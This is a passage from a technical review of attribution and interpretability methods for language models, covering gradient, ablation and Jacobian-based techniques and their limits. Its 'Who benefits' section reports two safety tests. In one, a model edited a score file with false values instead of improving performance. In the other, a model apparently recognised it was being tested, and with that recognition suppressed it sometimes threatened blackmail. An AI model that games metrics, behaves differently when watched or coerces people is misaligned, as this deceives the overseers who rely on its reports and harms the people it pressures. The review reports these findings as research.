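In the second experiment, the researchers made the same swap in prompts that asked for different facts. With "China" in place of "France", for example, the model should change its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The 192 trials covered four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions for each kind. The expected answer came first in 76 trials, or 40%, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. In most of the failures, the original concept was weak in the lens, so the model may represent it in another direction or calculate the answer without it.

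In a further test on 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues found that a small part of the vector for the intermediate concept had most of the effect on the model's answers. They estimated the vector without using the lens, then split it into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from affecting the relevant lens directions in later layers, the remainder's rate fell to 6%.

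The same directions hardly matter for other tasks. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was on the lens's list whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So a word on the list explains an output only if swapping it changes that output.

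This limits how much of an ordinary answer the lens can explain. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy to almost zero on the questions with an intermediate step. It had little effect on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, and it usually disturbed next-token predictions for ordinary text much less. On grade-school math problems, removal did less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. When a model writes "There are 12 pens", the intermediate result is in the generated prefix, and CAGE can attribute later output to it. An analyst has to look inside the model to find an intermediate result that it didn't write down.

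Gurnee and colleagues describe several other limits. The lens has one direction per token, so "photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". An extension that uses a list of about 12,700 common words can recover the whole word, but only if an analyst has put it on the list in advance. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, either because the model has not yet formed concepts like these or because the lens cannot detect them there. Some readings in later layers also make no sense. Readings that include "spider", "legs" and "eight" do not show how the model relates the three.

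### Whether these are the model's own parts

The learned features in an attribution graph come from a second network, called a transcoder, and its design affects what researchers find. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no learned feature that was active in all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A graph has a general "say 'during'" unit only if a researcher groups the specific features by hand.

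The type of transcoder also affects the graph. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The per-layer graph contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features that were merged in the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that merging makes the graph easier to read but may hide steps that the original model performs.

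The Jacobian lens avoids this choice because its directions come from the model's derivatives and vocabulary. But relying on the vocabulary is also a restriction, because the model's concepts may not correspond to single tokens.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, concerns a more general objection, that several internal accounts can fit the same behaviour (non-identifiability). For example, the lender that uses the smaller of two ratings could have a program that stores their sum, $u$, and the gap between them, $v$, and returns $(u - v)/2$. For ratings of 1 and 3, the sum is 4, the gap is 2 and the score is 1.

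One analyst says that the program works with the sum, $u$, and the gap, $v$. She raises the sum by 2 and correctly predicts a score of 2. Another says that it works with the smaller rating, $(u-v)/2$, and the larger one, $(u+v)/2$. He raises the smaller rating by 1 and leaves the larger alone, which changes the sum to 5 and the gap to 1, and he also correctly predicts a score of 2. Both accounts pass every test of this kind because they describe the same two stored numbers in different coordinates. Intervention can rule out an account that predicts the wrong result, but it can't always distinguish between the accounts that remain.

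A defender can reply that the choice often doesn't matter. Someone who wants to know whether Haiku's answer depends on an inferred state can accept any account in which changing the state changes the capital. Some findings also don't depend on one method. Gurnee and colleagues found "fight" in the lens at the start of the second line of a couplet, before Sonnet 4.5 had written "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned word also influenced the word before it. This agrees with the "rabbit" result, which came from a different model and method. Both studies come from Anthropic and share several authors, so the agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

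### Who benefits

Molnar, who favours treating a language model as a next-token classifier, complains that users have gained little from research into models' internals. The best reply comes from safety testing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test, run before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model had to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false values.

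In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The model did not blackmail him, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related concepts, it sometimes threatened blackmail. The model may therefore have behaved well partly because it recognised the test, which the testers could not have learned from its answer alone.

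These benefits go to the developer, because a customer who uses Claude through Anthropic's service cannot read or change its internal vectors and so cannot apply either method. For models with public weights, Anthropic has released code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive demonstration.

Many users also want to know which passage led to an error, such as an invented strike in the summary of an annual report, and the lens's list of concepts does not show this. An attribution graph does connect concepts to words in the prompt, but even after pruning it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and Ameisen and colleagues say that understanding one takes considerable time and effort.

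## Whether a word can be varied or removed

An importance score compares a model's output with what it would have been if part of the input had been different. For a numeric input, the analyst can simply enter another number, but for a word the analyst has to invent an alternative. Gradient methods shift the word's embedding by a tiny amount, and ablation methods delete the word or replace it. Anyone who treats a language model as an ordinary classifier needs at least one of these changes to be meaningful. Researchers who study a model's internals depend on them less, because they can change an activation without changing the text.

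### Many derivatives, one score

Because the coordinates of an embedding have no agreed meaning, the software by Miglani and colleagues combines their derivatives into one score per token. Two common ways to do this are to take the norm, which is the length of the gradient, or the dot product of the gradient with the embedding. They can rank tokens differently, as an example with only two coordinates shows:

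| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "missed" | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| "payments" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 2 |

The norm ranks "missed" first, and the dot product ranks "payments" first. The norm is the fastest rate at which the output can rise, over all directions in which the embedding can move. The dot product estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. Shrinking the embedding of "missed" changes only its first coordinate, where the derivative is zero, so its dot product is zero.

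Neither number measures the effect of replacing the word with another. If "made" has the embedding (2, −1), replacing "missed" with "made" lowers the second coordinate by 1, and the gradient predicts a change of −3. So replacing a token might change the output a lot even if its dot product is zero.

The norm also depends on the scale of the coordinates. A second network could store the second coordinate at three times the size and divide it by three in the next step. Its outputs would be the same, but the gradients would become (0, 1) and (1, 1/3), with norms of 1 and 1.05, so "payments" would now rank first. The dot products would still be 0 and 2. Similarly, the bank's weight for income depends on the unit income is measured in, but the weight times the value does not.

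The derivatives would be easier to read if embeddings encoded properties that people recognise, such as being an animal. A standard test is to train a simple model to predict such properties from the embeddings and to treat high accuracy as evidence that the embeddings contain them. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, applied this test to BERT's embeddings and then repeated it with meaningless properties. They used three published lists of properties that people associate with words:

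| List | Measure | Real properties | Shuffled properties | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | F1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | F1 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Binder | Rank correlation | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

F1 combines the share of predicted properties that are correct with the share of correct properties that the model predicts. Shuffled properties should be unpredictable, so their scores come from the structure of the lists, such as how many properties are rare. Abdelhalim and colleagues write that the shuffled lists score nearly as high as the real ones, but in their figures the shuffled lists score less than half as high. The results therefore support the weaker conclusion that accuracy on this test overstates how much meaning the embeddings contain. They also replaced each word's category with a random one, and F1 for the McRae list fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. However,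 the other properties stayed correct, which limited how far the score could fall. Even perfect accuracy would not show what any single coordinate represents, because each prediction uses all of them.

Moving to a later layer doesn't help. Abdelhalim and colleagues found that by the middle layers, the vector at each position had become a mixture of several positions and no longer resembled the original embedding. It is therefore unclear whether a score for that vector is a score for the word. According to Captum's tutorial, token scores also change from layer to layer.

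### The points between two words

Integrated Gradients scores a token by adding up the contributions of its embedding's coordinates, which it calculates from gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. The baseline might be a padding token, which fills unused space in a model's input. The point halfway between its embedding and that of "good" usually doesn't correspond to any word. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) argue that gradients at such points are unreliable because the model has learned to work only with real embeddings.

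Their method, DIG, bends the path towards real words. Starting from the word under study, it picks a suitable neighbour from the embedding table, adjusts the neighbour's coordinates so that each one moves only towards the baseline, and repeats from there. For DistilBERT on a dataset of film reviews, the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest word fell from 0.34 to 0.23. Because of the adjustment, most of the points are still not words. A variant, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), starts with equally spaced points on the straight line and looks for the word nearest to each.

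Sanyal and Ren tested the scores by removing the 20% of words with the highest scores and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class fell. In the DistilBERT example, it fell by an average of 0.25 with Integrated Gradients and 0.31 with DIG. They report that DIG did better in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) identifies a different problem. Integrated Gradients moves every word at once, so halfway along the path each word is halfway between the baseline and itself, and the sentence may mean something else. Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG) moves one word at a time and keeps the others unchanged. It also starts from a mask token, the placeholder that models such as BERT learn to fill in during training, instead of a padding token.

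Plain Integrated Gradients beat DIG on the removal test in all nine combinations when the mask was the baseline. For BERT on the same film reviews, the probability fell by 0.39 for SIG, 0.35 for Integrated Gradients and 0.29 for DIG. Changing the baseline had reversed the earlier result, and Enguehard concludes that the gaps between words may matter less than Sanyal and Ren supposed. These tests compare rankings of words, so they do not show how much any one word's score changes.

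SIG also turns out to be a form of ablation. Let $\bar{x}^i$ be the text with word $i$ masked. Adding up the coordinates of that word gives

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

which is the change in output when the analyst masks the word. The points along the path have no influence on this total, apart from numerical error. Two runs of the model, one with the word and one with the mask, would give the same score without any gradients. SIG then divides all scores by a common factor, which leaves the ranking alone. This may partly explain why SIG did well on a test that masks words. It also means that most of the computation was avoidable: scoring 2,000 long reviews took about five days with BERT.

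SIG also loses completeness. If we treat absent words in the "not good" example as masked, SIG gives "not" a score of 3 and "good" a score of 1 before rescaling, which add up to 4, but the log-probability rose by only 2. In Enguehard's experiment with BERT, the sum of the scores differed from the change in output by 4.82 on average, compared with 0.30 for Integrated Gradients.

### Four ways to remove a word

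Suppose an analyst wants to know how much "missed" matters in "The applicant missed two payments last year". There are at least four ways to take it out:

| Method | What the model receives | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The applicant two payments last year" | What if the writer had left the word out? |
| Mask or padding token | A placeholder in place of "missed" | What if there were a word here, but the model did not know which? |
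| Sampled replacement | For example, "The applicant made two payments last year" | What if another plausible word had been here? |
| Zero vector | All zeros in place of the word's embedding | What if the position held no token at all? |

Deletion is the only one of the four methods that a user can reproduce by leaving out the word. Deleting a word also moves every later word to an earlier position, and the score includes the effect of that shift.

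The question in the second row fits a mask token only if the model has learned what the mask means. GPT-2 has no mask token, and Enguehard suggests using a padding token for such models. But training does not teach a model to treat padding as missing information, and the padding token's embedding could happen to lie close to a real word's. A vector of zeros, which Giang Nguyen used as the baseline for OLMoE, has the same weakness.

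*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents the mask as an advantage of masked-diffusion models. These models learn to predict masked tokens at every position, so the mask is a trained state for "no information". Models that write from left to right have no equivalent. This supports using the mask as a baseline in a diffusion model. It gives less support to Integrated Gradients, which evaluates the model at points between the mask and the word, because training includes masks and whole words but no mixtures of the two.

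Replacing a word with sampled words avoids placeholders, but the score then depends on which words the analyst samples. Suppose the log-odds that the model recommends refusing the loan are 2 with "missed" or "skipped" and −1 with "made". Replacing "missed" with "made" gives "missed" a score of 3, and replacing it with "skipped" gives a score of 0. If a second model fills the gap with "missed" half the time, "made" 30% of the time and "skipped" 20% of the time, the average log-odds are 1.1 and the score is 0.9. The second model often puts back a word that is easy to guess from its context, so that word gets a low score even if the output depends on it.

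Captum deletes a field by default, but users can supply replacement text. In the prompt about Dave, the tutorial replaces "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and finds that "Palm Coast" raises the score for golf and lowers it for hiking. This result depends as much on Seattle as on Palm Coast. The software can make the comparison less arbitrary by averaging over several names, cities and occupations.

### Text unlike anything in training

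A common objection to ablation is that the altered text is out of distribution, meaning it differs from anything in the model's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal examined this problem in a 2021 paper. Deleting "missed" from "The applicant missed two payments last year" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so a change in the output may be due to the broken grammar. If deleting "missed" lowers the log-odds of a refusal by 1, but deleting almost any other word lowers them by 0.8, most of the effect is not specific to "missed". Miglani and colleagues warn that a model's outputs for such inputs may not be accurate, and recommend replacements that fit the context.

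The objection is stronger for replacing a word with a zero vector or a point halfway between two words, which no user can type, than for deleting it. People send chatbots sentences with missing words, and a developer who plans to shorten a prompt needs to know how the model handles the shorter version, even if it reads oddly.

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, try to limit the damage by adding a small amount of random noise to an embedding instead of removing the token. The method has three steps:

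1. For each token, find the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's prediction unchanged.
2. Take the smallest of these amounts.
3. Add that much noise to one token at a time and record how far the probability of the prediction falls.

The model predicts "basketball" after "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". If the name tolerates the least noise, its limit determines how much noise is added to every other token.

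The researchers compared Noiser with nine other methods on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Noiser had the highest faithfulness score for every model on all three tasks. However, the test blanks out random parts of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's score, so it favours methods that, like Noiser, identify tokens sensitive to damaged embeddings. In a second test, a larger model was given only the highest-scoring half of the words and had to predict the original model's prediction. It was right 51% of the time with words chosen by occlusion, which blocks out one part of the input at a time, and 45% with words chosen by Noiser. SIG scored lower than plain Integrated Gradients on two of the three tasks in the faithfulness test, so its success with sentiment classifiers did not reliably extend to text generation.

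Noiser limits the noise it adds so that the model's prediction stays the same, but the embedding of "James" plus noise is still not the embedding of any token.

ReAGent, by Zhao and Shan, replaces tokens with other real tokens. The replacements come from a second model, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that fills in masked words, so they should suit the sentence. If replacing a random set of tokens lowers the probability of the chosen token by 0.4, each replaced token gains $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ points and every other token loses 0.85. Over many random sets, the tokens that matter get the highest total scores. ReAGent stops once it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and still keep the chosen token among the top three predictions of the model being explained.

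Zhao and Shan also tried replacing words with random tokens from the vocabulary, which turns the text into nonsense. On one of their two faithfulness measures, random tokens did better than RoBERTa's guesses for all six models, with 5.6 against 2.3 for a GPT-2 model with 354 million parameters. On the other, they did better for four of the six. These results suggest that unnatural text is not the main problem, since nonsense should then have made the scores much worse. RoBERTa's clear advantage was speed. It needed 108 to 364 steps on average, depending on the model, while random tokens needed more than 3,000.

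This is not strong evidence for nonsense replacements, because both measures blank out parts of embeddings, which also makes the inputs unnatural. But it does mean that the main support for natural replacements is still the argument that a model's behaviour is more informative on text like its training data.

### Tokens, words, fields and sentences

Some of these difficulties come from removing pieces that are too small. In one of Enguehard's examples, the review "this is junk food cinema at its greasiest", Integrated Gradients and SIG both highlight "junk" and a fragment of "greasiest" that is no use to a reader, "gr" for one method and "ea" for the other.

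The city in the prompt about Dave raises the same problem. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can divide "Palm" into "Pal" and "m", and removing either piece from "Palm Coast" leaves a name that no real city in Florida has. Captum's tutorial therefore moves from tokens to five named fields (name, city, state, occupation and pronoun). It then groups city with state, so that "Palm Coast, FL" becomes "Seattle, WA" and never "Seattle, FL", and groups name with pronoun. With occupation as the third group, there are only eight combinations, so exact Shapley values are practical to compute.

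Grouping words hides their separate effects. An analyst who groups the name and pronoun can no longer tell whether the model reacted to "Dave" or to "His". Removing a whole sentence, the usual unit in ContextCite, leaves the remaining text grammatical. But "The applicant has not missed a payment" then gets a single score, which does not show how much depends on "not".

Grouping words can also change the scores of words outside the group. Suppose an answer appears only if three particular words are all in the prompt, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the analyst merges two of them into a phrase, the phrase and the remaining word each get 1/2, because both are necessary. The remaining word's score has risen by half, although the word and the model have not changed.

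*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureSHAP and tests it on two tasks, writing code from a description and summarising existing code. The method works like TokenSHAP but deletes larger units. A language model splits descriptions into requirements, and a parser splits code into statements.

To check the scores, the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences, such as one about zebras that navigate caves by sonar, and kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed exactly the same. TokenSHAP's original test lacked this safeguard, so its inserted words might have affected the answer. Across both tasks and four models, the inserted sentence received an average of 1% to 5% of the credit from FeatureSHAP and 4% to 10% from TokenSHAP. The test still favours the larger unit, because deleting the whole sentence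 restores the original prompt, which is certain to give the same output, while deleting one of its tokens leaves a damaged sentence that might not.

The saving in computation is clearer. Explaining a piece of generated code took about seven altered prompts with FeatureSHAP and 142 with TokenSHAP. With GPT-4.1-nano, the average cost was about 0.2 cents with FeatureSHAP and 1.5 cents with TokenSHAP. FeatureSHAP ran only the "essential combinations", which in TokenSHAP are the prompts with exactly one unit missing. If two requirements repeat each other, removing one leaves the other in the prompt, so both could score close to zero.

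The language model does not always split a description into the same units. When Vitale and colleagues had it split each description ten times, the most common split appeared in 86% of runs on average, but in only 20% for some descriptions. They acknowledge that a different split can produce different scores.

They also asked 37 people to rate six explanations. The researchers describe them as practitioners, but 18 were doctoral students, 8 were master's students and 7 worked in industry, and all came from the researchers' own academic network. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. The participants did not see token-level explanations of the same outputs, so the survey cannot show that they preferred larger units. They also could not see what the model relied on, so their faithfulness ratings reflect whether the highlighted parts were the ones they considered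 important.

One participant worried about accepting code that met the highlighted requirements but not the others. A requirement can have a deletion score close to zero either because the model failed to follow it or because the model would have met it without being told, so a developer has to read the code to see whether it meets the requirement.

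## How far a gradient-based linear approximation holds

Deleting or replacing words takes at least one extra run of the model for every altered text. A gradient takes less computation, because a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all tokens. How well those derivatives predict the model's output on a different text depends on how closely a linear function approximates the model. Researchers use "local linearity" to mean either that a linear function approximates the model near an input, or that it reproduces the model's output exactly at that input, even if it is wrong everywhere else.

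### Near an input, or only at it

The product $f(a, b) = ab$ shows the difference. At $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2), so the first-order approximation is

$$f(2 + \delta_a,\ 3 + \delta_b) \approx 6 + 3\delta_a + 2\delta_b$$

The true value has one more term, $\delta_a \delta_b$, which is tiny when both changes are small.

For the product $ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, gradient × input assigns 3 × 2 = 6 to $a$ and 2 × 3 = 6 to $b$. These scores sum to 12, which is twice the output of 6. Setting either input to zero removes all 6, but setting both to zero also removes only 6, so adding the scores counts the same loss twice.

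Treating one factor of $ab$ as a constant gives scores that add up to the output of 6. If $a$ is fixed at 2, the function becomes $2b$, so $b$ gets a score of 6 and $a$ gets 0. If $b$ is fixed at 3, the function becomes $3a$ and the scores are reversed. Shapley values with a baseline of zero also add up to 6, but each input gets 3.

The frozen functions match the product at (2, 3) but can be wrong even a short distance away:

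| Inputs | True product | First-order approximation | $a$ frozen ($2b$) | $b$ frozen ($3a$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (2.1, 3.1) | 6.51 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The first-order approximation is good for the small step in the second row but poor for the large step in the last row. It is exact in the third row because the product is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed.

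### An exact rewriting of one prediction

James Golden, an independent researcher, applied freezing to entire language models. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, starts from the observation that most operations in current models have the form $A(x) \cdot x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ itself depends on the input. He runs the model as usual, then treats $A(x)$ as a constant when he computes derivatives. This applies to three kinds of operation:

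| Operation | Formula | What Golden freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x / \sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)}$ | the divisor |
| Gated activation | $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx) \otimes Zx$ | the gate, $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ |
| Attention | $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\, V$ | the attention weights |

Here $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mathrm{Swish}(u) = u \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(u)$. The gated activation in the table is the one Llama 3 uses. For models that use Swish or a similar function in a slightly different way, Golden freezes the sigmoid factor.

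Swish on its own shows why this works. At $u = 2$, it returns 1.76. Its ordinary derivative there is 1.09, and multiplying that by the input gives 2.18, which is too high. The sigmoid factor is 0.88, which gives exactly 1.76 when multiplied by 2.

The derivatives of the modified computation form the detached Jacobian, which has one matrix $J^+_i$ for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the output embedding, the vector from which the model calculates its logits:

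$$y^* = \sum_i J^+_i(x^*)\, x^*_i$$

The sum has no constant term because the linear layers in these models have no bias terms. For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072.

Golden tested this on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, with models as large as a compressed 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the relative error was about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output. A later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), uses 64-bit numbers and reports errors below 10⁻¹³ for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error shrinks as numerical precision rises, which suggests that it is only rounding error.

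The later version also replaces "locally linear" with "pointwise linear", which is more accurate. Golden writes that the detached Jacobian a short distance away "will be extremely different because the manifold is highly curved". He adds that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of real tokens and nobody needs to explore the space between them. That is a fair defence of using the method to describe one prediction. But an analyst who wants to know how a different word would have changed the prediction has to run the model on the new text and calculate new matrices.

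The tiny error is also weaker evidence than it appears. For any output $y$ and any nonzero embedding $x_0$, the matrix $y x_0^\top / \lVert x_0 \rVert^2$ maps $x_0$ exactly to $y$. An analyst could assign this matrix to the opening token and zero matrices to all the others, and the sum would reproduce the prediction exactly while crediting only the opening token. Golden's matrices are more informative because they follow the model's own operations, but one can't tell this from the size of the error.

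### What the matrices contain

Golden's more substantial finding is that the matrices have very low rank, which means that they respond strongly to only a few directions. He measures this with the stable rank,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i S_i^2}{S_{\max}^2}$$

where the singular values $S_i$ are the strengths of the matrix's separate directions. A matrix with only one active direction has a stable rank of 1. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

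The strongest directions often correspond to recognisable words. Llama 3.2 3B continues the sentence about Marin with "most", and the main output directions match "most" and "first". The input directions match "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that have no clear connection to the sentence. Golden can repeat the analysis for each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicts "only", words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit" are clearly present by layer 25, and "only" becomes prominent in later layers.

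The weaker directions of a matrix can matter even when its stable rank is low. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of about 2. If an embedding has almost no component along the strongest direction, most of its contribution comes from the other 99.

Golden also used the matrices to steer models. He took a matrix from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a different prompt, and mixed the result into that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". He considers this evidence that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations. However, he reports three pilot examples, and in each he applied a matrix to a prompt for which it is not exact. The results show that the matrix carries information about its original phrase,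 but not that it correctly measures how much each word in that phrase contributed to the output.

The full calculation is slow for long texts. It took about 10 seconds for eight tokens with Llama 3.2 3B. A faster method finds only the strongest directions. The longest input Golden tested with it was a little over 400 tokens, with one direction per token.

### How the choice of what to freeze affects the credit

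A gated activation is the product of two quantities that both depend on the text. Suppose that in "not good", "not" gives the gate a value of 2 and "good" gives the other factor a value of 3, so the output is 6. Golden freezes the gate, so "good" receives all 6 points. An analyst could instead freeze the other factor and the sigmoid inside the gate. The result would still be linear in $x$ and exactly equal to the output, but "not" would receive all 6 points. Using half of each derivative of the product would also be exact and would give each word 3 points.

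Attention has the same structure, since it multiplies attention weights by values. Freezing these weights gives a token credit for the content it passes on, but not for directing attention to another token. Attribution graphs also freeze the attention weights, so they have the same limitation, as in the "Aunt Sally" example.

Exactness doesn't determine which version is right, so analysts who report scores from a detached Jacobian should also report what they froze, just as users of Integrated Gradients should report the baseline.

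### Gradients of a whole distribution

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, keep the ordinary derivatives and change what they explain. Let $y$ be the model's final vector, so that the logits are $Wy$, and let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $t$. The influence of the token is

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$$

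where $v$ is a direction that represents some aspect of the prediction. The influence is the fastest rate at which $y$ can move along $v$ as the token's embedding changes. Calculating all of $J_t$ would take thousands of backward passes, but $v^\top J_t$ takes one for all tokens together. Unlike the Jacobian lens, which averages derivatives over many prompts, this method uses the derivatives for the prompt under study.

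| Method | Direction $v$ | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | the row of $W$ for a chosen token | that token's logit |
| Fisher Scope | the direction in which a small change to $y$ most alters the probabilities | the whole distribution |
| Temperature Scope | $y$ divided by its length | how sharply peaked the distribution is |

Semantic Scope is the norm of the logit's gradient, so it depends on how the network scales its coordinates, and it has no sign. In one example, Llama 3.2 is given an instruction and predicts "truthful", and the word with the highest score is "deceive". The score doesn't show whether "deceive" raised or lowered the logit.

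Temperature Scope works because the length of $y$ multiplies every logit. Doubling the length therefore sharpens the probabilities exactly as a temperature of 0.5 does.

Explaining a change in the whole distribution is harder. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Before the analyst changes anything, the divergence between the original prediction and the current one is zero, its lowest possible value. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so a first-order attribution would give every token a score of zero. The leading term is quadratic:

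$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top J_t^\top F J_t\, \delta, \qquad F = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the embedding and $p$ is the vector of probabilities. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, for example, moving their logits apart by 0.2 gives a divergence of about 0.005. Moving them apart by 0.1 gives about a quarter of that.

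The matrix $F$ depends only on $W$ and the model's probabilities, so this second-order measure needs no second derivatives of the network. Fisher Scope keeps only the strongest direction of $F$. When Liu and colleagues used up to 256 directions with Llama 3.2 1B, the results improved only slightly. They acknowledge that the method still treats the network itself as linear, because it assumes that changes in $y$ are proportional to changes in the embedding.

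Fisher Scope is useful when many next words would be acceptable. In a translation of Dante by Llama 3.2 3B, "mondo" has an obvious equivalent, "world", and most of the influence on "world" came from "mondo". For a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent, the model spread its probability over several wordings. The logit of any one word would explain only one of those wordings, while Fisher Scope traced the whole distribution to several words of the Italian phrase.

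### Ten settings out of twelve

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, in which a model must predict the last word of a story passage, and 1,000 German-to-English translations of talks. They tested six models of one to four billion parameters on both datasets. In each of these 12 settings, they compared the best Scope with the better of two older methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input.

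The best Scope was significantly better than the older methods in 10 settings. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients did better for Gemma 3 4B on translation. Picking the best of three Scopes from the same results favors the Scopes, but this doesn't fully explain their lead, since Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both older methods in 11 settings. The margins were small. For Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, the scores without their minus signs were 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for gradient × input and 0.26 for random tokens.

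The outcome also depended on how the researchers removed tokens. When they used padding tokens instead of zero vectors, a Scope had the best or joint best average in all 12 settings, including the one where Integrated Gradients previously had the best average. For Gemma 3 1B on LAMBADA, however, all the attribution methods now scored 0.80 or 0.81, so this setting provides little basis for ranking them.

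Liu and colleagues were surprised that Fisher and Temperature Scopes did so well, because these methods ignore the correct token and the test measures only that token's probability. They suggest that the words that move the whole distribution are also the ones the likely predictions depend on. Removing such words may instead disrupt the model in general, which would lower the correct token's probability. In either case, the experiment shows that gradients can pick out important tokens for a large intervention, but not that they predict the size of the effect.

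### When the gradient is close to zero

A gradient can be zero even though the input matters, as with the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. This is known as saturation. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, propose to fix this with second derivatives. The second-order approximation is

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

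where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. For the product $ab$ this is exact. Going from (2, 3) to (0, 0), the gradient predicts a change of −12 and the Hessian adds 6, which gives the correct −6.

The Hessian can correct for a slope that is already changing at the input, but not for a bend farther away. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate saturation with $f(u) = \log(1 + e^u)$, which is almost flat when $u$ is very negative. At $u = -6$, the first and second derivatives are both about 0.0025. If $u$ rises to 2, the function increases by 2.12. The gradient gives a predicted increase of 0.02, and adding the second-order term raises it only to 0.10.

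HETA combines the Hessian with two other measures. The score of token $i$ is

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

- $M_i$ is the token's share of the information that flows to the prediction through attention. These shares sum to one.
- $S_i$ measures the size of the second derivatives for the token's own embedding.
- $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token masked.

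The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5, so a token with a share of 0.2, a curvature of 1 and a divergence of 0.4 scores 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.14.

Pramanik and colleagues say that the Hessian captures interactions between tokens, but they define $S_i$ using only the second derivatives within one token's embedding. If $a$ and $b$ in the product were tokens with one coordinate each, both would have an $S_i$ of zero, because the only nonzero second derivative is the one taken with respect to both. Masking can detect this interaction, since the output changes when either input is removed. But masking is a form of ablation, so HETA's success is not purely evidence for a better local approximation. The sum also combines $S_i$, which depends on the scale of the embeddings, with $I_i$, which doesn't. If a network stored its embeddings at three times the scale and corrected for it in the next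 step, $S_i$ would be nine times smaller and $I_i$ would stay the same.

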